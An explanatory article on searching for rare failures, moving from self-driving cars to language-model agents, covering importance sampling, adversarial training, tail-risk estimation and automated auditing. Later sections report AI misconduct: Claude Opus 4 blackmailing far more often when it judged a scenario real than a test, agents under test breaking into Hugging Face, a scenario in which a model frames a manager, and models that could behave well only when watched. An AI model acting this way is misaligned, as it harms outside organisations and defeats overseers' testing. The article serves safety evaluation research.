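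A rough calculation shows that such a record reveals more about crashes than about deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about 380 reported crashes in 200 million miles, and 68% fewer would be about 120. With that many crashes, chance causes an error of only about 9%. How well a study matches the human drivers to the same streets and hours probably matters more. Over the same distance, human drivers would cause about 2.2 deaths, and even a fleet no safer than they are would have an 11% chance of causing none.

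The record also barely reflects the problems behind the four recalls. The three concerning school buses, construction zones and smoke involved no collisions or injuries that the companies knew of, and the flooded car was empty. Streetsblog points out that crash statistics leave out cars that pass school buses or obstruct emergency workers. A fleet can crash much less often than people do and still break a rule that nearly every human driver knows, and if it breaks that rule often enough, it may eventually hit a child.

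It is hard to tell how much of the good record is due to simulation. Waymo also credits its combined use of cameras, lidar and radar, its detailed maps, and a separate program in the car that checks every planned path and can block a dangerous one. Another program, which Waymo calls the Critic, looks for bad driving on the road and in simulation. The recall reports also list remote assistance and limits on where the cars may go. After the April flood, before it had a permanent fix, Waymo reduced the danger by keeping cars away from roads that might flood.

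Measuring the contribution of simulation would require a similar fleet developed without it, and no such fleet exists. Waymo's cars had already driven nearly 200 million miles when the company introduced the world model in February 2026, so the model's contribution must be smaller still, unless Waymo had used it for a long time before announcing it.

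## Does training on found failures make a system safer?

When a search finds a failure, engineers can rewrite the part of the program that caused it. If a neural network does the driving, there may be no such part to rewrite, so they usually add the failure to the training data and train the network further. This doesn't always work. In University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), the engineer Henry Liu describes a "seesaw problem", in which training solves one problem, but an unexpected side of that problem or a completely new one appears later.

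### Why a network doesn't learn from rare hazards

Suppose a car often passes a parked lorry that hides the pavement. If the car slows down, it loses 1 point for the delay. Once in a million passes, a child runs out, and a car that has not slowed down hits the child and loses 10 million points. A car that never slows down therefore loses an average of 10 points per pass, so the car should slow down.

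A network trained on 100,000 passes drawn from p(x) has a 90% chance of never seeing the child. In that case, every pass teaches it not to slow down. Longer training helps less than one might expect, because of the large variance that Liu and Feng describe. With 1,000 passes per batch, about 999 batches in 1,000 contain no child. In the remaining batch, the average penalty for not slowing is 10,000 points, a thousand times the true figure.

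Importance sampling offers a remedy, which Jordan Frank, Shie Mannor and Doina Precup applied to reinforcement learning in 2008. The simulator makes the child run out in, say, half of the passes, and the training program multiplies the effect of each pass by its likelihood ratio. That ratio is 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002 for passes with the child and about 2 for the others. The average cost of not slowing is

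0.5 × 0.000002 × 10,000,000 = 10 points,

exactly as before. The objective has not changed, but the network now gets many small corrections instead of a rare enormous one.

*FIRE* (2022) uses these weights to train a program that moves computing jobs between servers that occasionally fail. The program learns by *Q-learning*, which estimates the long-run reward for each action and corrects the estimate after every step. If ε is the true probability of a failure and ε̂ is the raised probability, *FIRE* multiplies the correction by ε/ε̂ after a failure and by (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) otherwise.

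The weights are only as accurate as the estimate of p(x). If a tester estimated that the child ran out less than once in 10 million passes, the network would learn not to slow down, however many simulated children appeared in its training.

Leaving out the weights changes what the network optimises. Suppose the hazard is a shopping trolley, and the penalty for hitting it is 100,000 points. If a trolley appears once in every million times the car passes a parked lorry, not slowing loses 0.1 points on average. That is less than the penalty for the delay, so the car should keep its speed. If half of the training passes contain a trolley and the program does not weight them, not slowing appears to lose 50,000 points on average, so the car will learn to slow down at every parked lorry.

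This distortion arises because the car must choose its speed before it knows whether a trolley will appear. Once the trolley is in view, the best response is the same no matter how rare trolleys are. A flexible enough network can therefore learn emergency manoeuvres from unweighted runs without driving worse the rest of the time.

### Training against an opponent

Adversarial training goes further and gives up the ordinary frequencies altogether. In 2017 Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced *robust adversarial reinforcement learning*, in which a second network learns to disturb the first, for example by pushing a simulated robot. The two networks train in turns. If θ stands for the parameters of the system under test and ψ for those of the opponent, the training looks for

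max over θ of (min over ψ of the expected reward).

The system thus prepares for the worst disturbances the opponent can produce, whatever their probability.

Zhang and colleagues introduced *closed-loop adversarial training* (CAT) for driving in 2023. It starts from a recorded traffic scene and generates possible paths for another vehicle. It then chooses one likely to hit the ego vehicle as it currently drives, so the attacks change as the ego vehicle improves.

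An opponent trained only to cause collisions will also cause unavoidable ones. If the ego vehicle crashes whatever it does, every action gets the same penalty, and the driving network can't learn which action is better. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attacks to Curricula* that such scenarios push a network towards overcautious driving. Presumably the network learns that it can avoid the penalty only by hanging back before the danger develops.

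*Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) describes an opponent that aims for near misses instead of crashes, so that the network also trains on manoeuvres that work. Near misses are also more common. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that SHRP2, a large study of everyday driving, recorded hundreds of crashes but thousands of near-crashes. According to Liu, near misses are a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated tests.

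Liu's team, which earlier developed dense reinforcement learning, trained a driving program on both crashes and near misses. University of Michigan Engineering reports a 90% improvement in safety performance at Mcity, the university's test track. This is the largest claim for this kind of training and the only recent one involving a track. But the announcement does not define safety performance, give the rates before and after, or specify how closely the test situations resembled the training ones.

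### Results on new roads

Mei and colleagues took 480 nine-second scenes from recordings published by Waymo and rebuilt them in the MetaDrive simulator. They trained on 382 scenes and tested on the other 98. To avoid unsolvable attacks, they had a simple rule-based driver attempt each generated scenario. They then used direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred outputs more likely than rejected ones, to steer the generator towards scenarios that this driver could survive.

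The number of unsolvable scenarios fell from 606 to 20, out of roughly 15,000. The remaining attacks left about as little time to react as before, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds. But the rule-based driver knew exactly where every other vehicle would go. A car without that knowledge might be unable to avoid a crash in some of the scenarios counted as solvable.

The team also trained a second network to predict how likely the current driving network was to pass each scenario, and used the hardest scenarios most often. The table shows average results over several training runs.

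| Training scenarios | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Route completed, ordinary | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Route completed, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| CAT | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 67.7% |
| Solvable attacks, chosen at random | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% |
| Solvable attacks, hardest ones favoured | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% | 71.7% |

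Adversarial training reduced crashes in both kinds of traffic, and the cars completed more of their routes. The full method also brought the crash rate in ordinary traffic below 16% after 564,000 simulator steps, compared with 950,000 for CAT. The evidence that removing unsolvable attacks helps is weaker, because doing so lowered the crash rate in ordinary traffic by only 1.2 percentage points compared with CAT, less than the typical variation between training runs.

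Even the best of these networks still crashed in about one in eight ordinary scenes. The study shows that attacks can help a network that fails often, but it gives little evidence about whether they help a mature system that fails once in a million runs.

### Failures from a different search

A network might learn to beat one kind of attacker without becoming safer in general. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, tested this by training networks against different attackers and then swapping the attackers. The three attackers were CAT, a hand-written rule, and their own method, SAGE. SAGE trains one generator to favor dangerous paths and another to favor realistic ones, and a tester can set how aggressive the attacks are by blending the two generators' parameters. During training, SAGE gradually makes the attacks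 more aggressive and more frequent.

The table gives collision rates on test scenarios from two of the attackers and in ordinary traffic.

| Trained against | CAT's attacks | Rule-based attacks | Ordinary traffic | Route completed, ordinary | Average speed, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 45.4% | 46.1% | 23% | 72% | 9.0 |
| CAT | 29.8% | 38.9% | 18% | 67% | 7.2 |
| Rule-based attacker | 34.8% | 29.3% | 13% | 63% | 6.0 |
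| SAGE | 30.7% | 33.4% | 16% | 77% | 9.3 |

Some of the gain carried over to attacks the system had not trained against. Training against CAT cut collisions by 15.6 points on CAT's attacks but by only 7.2 points on the rule-based ones. Training against the rule-based attacker cut them by 16.8 points on its attacks and 10.6 on CAT's. On each set of attacks, SAGE did nearly as well as the system trained on those attacks, although it had trained against neither, which suggests that variety in the attacks helps. The figures vary by about 3 to 5 points between training runs, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

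The swap is also a fairly mild test. All three attackers change the path of another vehicle in the same simulator, so the results don't show whether the training helps with a wet road or a faulty sensor.

### Safer or just slower

The network that trained against the rule-based attacker had the fewest collisions in ordinary traffic, but it drove a third more slowly than the network with no adversarial training and completed less of its route, which gave it fewer chances to crash. Dividing each network's collision rate in ordinary traffic by the share of the route it completed gives a rough rate per full route. By this measure, the rule-trained network ties with the SAGE-trained one at 0.21, compared with 0.32 for the network with no adversarial training.

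On CAT's attacks, the same adjustment gives 0.61 for the rule-trained network and 0.68 for the network trained without attacks. This is a 10% reduction, compared with 23% in the raw collision rates, so more than half of the gain that seemed to carry over may come from slower driving.

Nie and colleagues suggest a reason for such caution. Training on behaviour that is possible but extremely unlikely can make a car overcautious, which is the shopping-trolley problem again. But adversarial training doesn't always have this effect. In their study, training with CAT reduced the share of ordinary routes that the car completed from 72% to 67%. Mei and colleagues used the same simulator and recordings from the same source, but in their study CAT raised the share from 73.7% to 75.7%. The effect seems to depend on training details that neither study isolates.

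### How a repair can cause new failures

A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so an update that improves its behavior in one can worsen it in another. Researchers call the loss of previously learned skills *catastrophic forgetting*. Nie and colleagues report that SAGE reduces this problem, because the network it trains also does well in ordinary traffic. That is good evidence that the network can still drive normally, but it doesn't show whether particular failures came back.

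An overall crash rate can hide such changes. In the study by Mei and colleagues, the best method reduced crashes on the 98 ordinary test scenes from about 18 to about 12. It could have prevented crashes in six scenes and caused no new ones, or prevented them in 14 and caused new ones in eight. A tester has to compare the two networks scene by scene to find out which happened.

In the earlier example with two failure modes, a car followed too closely if its measurement error was above 4 and braked too hard if it was below −3.5. Suppose a search finds only the crashes from following too closely, and engineers retrain the car until those disappear. The failure probability falls by just 12%. If retraining also makes the car quicker to brake, so that an error of −3.2 is enough to cause a crash from behind, the failure probability rises to 6.9 × 10⁻⁴, or 2.6 times its original value. Repeating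 the original search, with its proposal still centred on 4, would find no failures.

One protection against old failures is to keep training on them. Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure did this with a cruise controller in *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (2022). After each round of training, they searched for dangerous situations by varying the speeds of the two cars and the gap between them, and added the results to a library. Half of the next round's training runs came from the library, with recent additions used more often. After three rounds, the oldest situations would supply about 8% of all runs, the next 17% and the newest 25%. They report that repeating the process greatly reduced collisions.

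A library protects only against failures that someone has already found. A tester can look for new ones with differential stress testing, which searches for situations that the old version of the system handles and the new version does not.

### Keeping some failures for testing

Rerunning the failures that the search found shows whether the retrained network can handle those exact situations, but a network that passes may have memorised them. The rule of three does not apply to these reruns, because the failures are not a random sample of the situations the car might meet.

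Some of the apparent improvement after training may be due to chance. Suppose a search reports 100 failures from a simulator with some randomness, and each situation causes a crash half the time. On a rerun, about 50 will pass even if nobody has changed the network. A fair comparison therefore requires rerunning the old version too.

Testers can instead set aside part of the failures before training, but a random split is often not enough. Adaptive stress testing tends to return near-copies of one failure, so a random split would put copies in both the training and test sets, and the network would in effect be tested on failures it had trained on. Keeping whole failure modes, or whole stretches of road, out of training is safer. Mei and colleagues separated their scenes this way before training. In *Adv-BMT* (2025), a network trained on equal numbers of ordinary and collision scenes was tested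 on 100 unaltered validation scenes and 100 collision versions of them. But *Adv-BMT*'s own generator made the collision versions, so this test, unlike swapping the attackers, can't show whether the gain extends to other attacks.

Even a well-chosen test set consists of the old version's failures, and the new version may fail in other scenarios. The tester therefore also needs to search the new version for failures, with at least the same computing budget. Estimating its failure rate by importance sampling also requires a new proposal distribution, since the old one may hardly ever sample the new failures.

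A test set also becomes less reliable when a team reuses it to choose between systems. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a network, each of which would fail 10% of situations like those in the test set, and tests them all on the same 100 cases. If they fail on different cases by chance, the best will probably show a failure rate of about 5%. A team that keeps this version and reports 5% is reporting half the true rate, even though it never trained on the test cases. For the final figure, it needs another test set that it uses only once.

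### Find, fix and search again

Practitioners can reply that no single repair has to be perfect, because engineers fix each failure they find and then search again. The system improves over many rounds. If retraining makes it worse, developers can also correct a fault by hand or restrict where a car may drive.

The arithmetic supports this reply if repairs generalise. Suppose each round removes a share r of the remaining failure probability and adds back a share a through new failures. Each round then multiplies the failure probability by 1 − r + a. With r = 20% and a = 5%, ten rounds reduce it by about 80%. With r = 20% and a = 25%, ten rounds increase it by about 63%, even though every round fixes real faults.

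Koopman's objection concerns r. In his case with 100,000 kinds of surprise, r is only about 1% per billion test miles, so ten rounds of a billion miles each would remove less than a tenth of the risk, even if no repair introduced a new fault.

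## Searching for rare failures of language-model agents

The same methods can test a language model or an *agent*, which is a language model that acts through tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. The simulator is a synthetic user, office or computer, and the disturbances are the text the model receives, such as requests, incoming emails and the results of its commands. A failure is a harmful answer or action. A second language model usually judges the run, because no simple measurement identifies these failures the way the distance between two cars identifies a collision.

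Language models also add their own randomness. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the program normally draws one at random. The same request can therefore get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. A tester with access to the model knows p(x) exactly for this part of the randomness, which is never true of traffic or weather, but still has to estimate the distribution of users' requests.

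### From thousands of tests to billions of uses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that a typical test set contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model receives billions a day. If a model passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, which would mean three million failures in a billion uses.

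Many tests also sample only one answer to each question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round their safety training. For each request, they compared the single answer produced by always choosing the most probable token with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

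| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The model that judged these answers may have wrongly flagged some of them as harmful. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 50,000 would flag at least one answer for about 18% of requests. That error rate would account for Olmo's entire figure, but not for the much higher figures for the Llama and Qwen models.

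### Rare tokens in very small models

In an early study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) simplified the problem so that they could check their answers. They used models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any commercial model. They fed these models random strings of tokens, such as fragments of Python code or English words, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next one. The model always chose its top token, so only the input was random.

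They ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions to find the true probabilities, and selected target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then gave each estimation method about 65,500 runs, too few for direct Monte Carlo sampling to produce most of these events even once.

Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling. One used gradients to find which input tokens made the target more likely, then sampled those tokens more often. The other changed the input one token at a time in a random walk towards the target. A third method recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, without searching for ones that produced the target. It split each record into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned the records from 65,500 runs into 4.3 billion artificial records, but the result is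 right only if the two parts are independent.

Importance sampling was the most accurate on average, followed by the recombination method. The comparison has two weaknesses. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its "true" probability is uncertain by around 50%. Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because many estimates were zero.

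Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a tester would not have those true values. They used a scoring method that allows estimates of zero, and found that importance sampling over inputs often returned zero for the rarest tokens because none of the sampled inputs produced them. Their method applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal activity. It was usually more accurate than recombination when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. Recombination tended to overestimate, so it did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they might be for a catastrophic failure.

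### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimated the risk of a large deployment from a small sample of queries. For each query they measured the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer shows the bad behaviour. This probability is more informative than a simple pass, because a query that has never produced a harmful answer may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

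Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The method uses a result from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of maximums. If P(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, then for many distributions and large n,

−log P(n) ≈ C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate them from the ten riskiest queries in the sample and extend the curve to larger n.

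Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies it by two thirds. The forecast is that one query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has at least 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%. A deployment with 100,000 queries should therefore include one that produces the bad behaviour about once in 60 attempts, although no query in the sample produced it more than about once in 10,000 attempts.

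For the main test, another model wrote 100,000 queries requesting information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers calculated how likely each query was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku or the base version of either give a specific harmful sentence in reply. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical model. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

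The method also worked when the failure was an action. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. However, a model's answers to these questions may be a poor guide to what it does as an agent with real tools.

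These forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six. They also depend on users sending the same kinds of query as the testers did. If the sample lacks a kind of request that triggers failures in a different way, the ten riskiest queries contain no information about those failures.

### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling can estimate the elicitation probability of a single query from fewer sampled answers. The proposal distribution is an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often.

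Angell and colleagues alter the model by *activation steering*, adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity as it writes. They find the pattern by comparing the model's activity on safe and unsafe examples. To keep the importance weights stable, they can blend the altered model with the original or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. On the 313 harmful requests, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

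They then had another model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about one time in a million. For the riskiest of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19%. Direct sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings quickly produced harmful answers, but 10,000 samples are too few to check an estimate of one in a million. The altered model might have missed the main way the original would fail. The risk for one wording is also a poor guide to the risk across all the ways users might ask.

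Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went on to much rarer events. Their proposal is a copy of the model with slightly different parameters, which they train in repeated rounds:

1. The current copy writes 128 short texts.
2. The program adjusts the copy to increase a score that tracks the event. If the event is the appearance of a certain token, the score is the average log-probability of that token over all positions in the text.
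3. A penalty in the same adjustment discourages the copy from departing too far from the original model's next-token probabilities. The program strengthens the penalty if the weights become too uneven, as measured by the effective sample size.

After 300 rounds, the program stops training the copy, draws new texts from it and weights them in the usual way. Unlike activation steering, this method can start without examples of the failure.

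The researchers tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion. In most events, a particular token appeared within the next 10 to 50 tokens. In others, three words appeared together or a simple classifier rated the text as profane. The table shows how many texts each method needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value.

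| Event | Probability | Direct Monte Carlo | Altered copy, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, GPT-2, 10 tokens of text | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 |
| One token, GPT-2, 50 tokens of text | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 |
| One token, Gemma-2, 10 tokens of text | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 135 million | 1,445 |
| Three words in a set order, GPT-2 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 |
| Three words in any order, GPT-2 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 |

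Training each copy takes another 38,400 texts. With those texts included, the saving in computing is about 950-fold for the second row, 35-fold for the fourth and 11-fold for the last. Direct Monte Carlo took less computing for three-word events with probabilities of about one in 10,000 or higher.

The rarest events had probabilities near 10⁻⁹. For 60 GPT-2 events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of repeated estimates from 128 texts typically fell within a factor of 15 of the true probability. This is much looser than the 10% error used in earlier examples, but it is enough to distinguish a failure that would happen once in a billion uses from one that would happen a thousand times.

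Yang and colleagues could check such small probabilities because the event in each case was the appearance of a particular token. At every position in an ordinary text, the model calculates the probability that this token comes next. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears, then averaging the sums over many texts, gives an accurate reference value even if the token never appears. No such shortcut exists for an event like "the agent deletes a company's database".

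### What is unproven for frontier models

Gemma-2 needed about four times as many texts as GPT-2 for the same kind of event. Two models are too few to show a trend, but these studies provide no evidence that the savings hold for the best commercial models, which are far larger than Gemma-2.

Choosing the score is probably harder. When the event is a token appearing, the token's probability is an almost ideal score. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest scoring a necessary step, such as issuing the delete command. In their preliminary experiments, the method tolerated some mismatch between the score and the event, but the error grew with the mismatch. If the score doesn't capture one way of failing, the penalty can't correct the omission, and the effective sample size may still look adequate.

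The weights also become unstable over long texts, as they do over long drives, and a working agent may write many thousands of tokens. If the average squared ratio is 1.02 per token and the tokens are independent, the average squared weight is 2.7 over 50 tokens but about 10⁸⁶ over 10,000. Feng and colleagues altered traffic only at a few critical moments, and altering the language model in the same way would avoid this problem. Angell and colleagues used a simple version of this idea by switching back to the original model, but they tested it on single answers from models that don't write out their reasoning first.

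They also describe how to extend the estimate to a conversation. If the same simulated user talks to both versions of the model, the probabilities of the user's replies cancel out, so the weights depend only on the probabilities of the model's own words. The result is a failure rate for conversations with that simulated user. Its accuracy for real users depends on how closely the simulation resembles them, just as the accuracy of a car's estimated crash rate depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

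Both ways of altering a model require access to its internal workings, which the developer of a commercial model has but an outside tester usually lacks.

### One model audits another

*Automated auditing* can work without that access. Petri, a widely used tool that Fronsdal and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives a language model called the auditor a short description of a situation to explore. The auditor invents the details, writes the user's messages and makes up the results of the target model's tool calls. When the conversation ends, a judge model scores it for various kinds of misconduct. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), Petri comes with 173 starting descriptions and 38 scoring scales.

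*Shallow Beliefs* used 101 of the descriptions and eight of the scales, and added some fixed scenarios. In one, the target works as an assistant at a trading firm. It learns from emails that the board will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can fabricate the evidence. The researchers ran this scenario 100 times per model and counted how often the model framed the manager.

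The newest result comes from an attempt to reproduce a real incident from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) divides the agents' misconduct into four steps. The researchers gave an auditor a general description of the behaviour in each step, with little or no information about the original environment. The language model GLM 5.2 was both auditor and target, and Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge. The auditor eventually elicited all four kinds of behaviour, but the number of attempts varied widely between steps, and the second step accounted for most of the total cost.

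This suggests that auditors with enough computing time can find serious misconduct without a detailed copy of the environment. It is weaker evidence that an audit would have predicted the incident, because the researchers already knew which behaviours to describe. A tester working before the incident would have had to think of them. The target was also a different model from the one that broke into Hugging Face.

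Like falsification, auditing finds failures but doesn't measure how often they occur in real use. If an auditor succeeds in 30 of 100 conversations, the 30% reflects the auditor's skill as well as the target's behaviour. Converting it to a real-world failure rate would require the probability of each scenario in real use, which nobody knows. If an auditor makes 1,000 independent attempts without success, the rule of three puts that auditor's success rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but a better auditor might succeed more often.

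The auditor can also fail for reasons unrelated to the target's safety. *ANCHOR* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing command-line agents, reports that existing auditors often refuse to play a malicious user or fail to draw out harmful actions. The target then looks safer than it is. ANCHOR uses auditors that will play a malicious user and bases its scenarios on real cases of harm.

An auditor may produce contrived plots that no user would ever create, much like driving tests in which another car simply rams the car being tested. Cohen suggests a rule for choosing among proposals that find a rare event quickly: pick the one whose discoveries are least surprising under ordinary conditions. This rule would favour everyday office tasks over elaborate traps, but applying it to an auditor would require a model of ordinary requests, and Cohen's proof covers only sequences of independent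 draws.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that the system behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. This is reasonable for a car's planner, which responds to the positions of other vehicles whether they are real or simulated. A language model may behave differently in a test, because its training data includes text about AI testing and a simulated office may contain clues such as implausible names or an unusually easy opportunity to misbehave.

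Lynch and colleagues measured the effect in *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study of models in fictional companies. In one experiment, they told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. This doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour, since the runs may have differed in other ways, and Anthropic has replaced that model several times since. But a gap this large could make a test result badly misleading.

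Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but in only 0.01% of tasks that it recognises as tests, and it recognises 95% of tests. The measured failure rate is

0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.01% ≈ 0.06%,

about 17 times too low. More tests of the same kind would make this wrong figure more precise. Importance sampling would not correct it either, because the weights adjust for how often a situation arises and not for a difference between the test and the real situation.

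Wu and Hilton discuss the extreme case, a model that behaves well whenever it finds signs of training or testing and badly otherwise. They suggest testing it on a distribution of inputs so wide that every real input has some probability, however small, and then estimating the probability of a catastrophic action. Any real input could then appear in a test, so the model could no longer avoid detection by distinguishing test inputs from real ones.

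Finding those inputs might still be impossible, because the model could misbehave only when it receives something a tester cannot produce, such as a valid digital signature. Wu and Hilton give the similar example of a program that scrambles its input with a standard cryptographic function. No practical search can find an input that leads to a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. They therefore remain interested in methods that estimate a probability from a model's internal activity, even though importance sampling did better in their experiments.

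### Tests connected to live systems

A more realistic environment gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested, and the easiest way to add realism is to use real software and real networks. But unlike a simulated car, an agent can do real damage if its commands reach a real computer. In 2026, some test environments that developers had thought were isolated were in fact connected to live systems, and agents under test harmed outside organisations. The break-in at Hugging Face was one such case. METR, a research organisation that investigated the break-in, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. They apparently knew they were in a test but attacked a real company anyway.

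Searching for failures increases this danger because it aims to make failures common. A proposal that makes a destructive action a thousand times as frequent also makes the damage a thousand times as frequent in a connected environment. The altered copies that importance sampling uses are deliberately less safe than the original model.

The reproduction of the Hugging Face incident avoided the problem by having the auditor write the replies to the target's commands, so the target had no real network to attack. But an auditor that improvises a whole computer system can contradict itself, and the target may infer from the contradictions that it is being tested.
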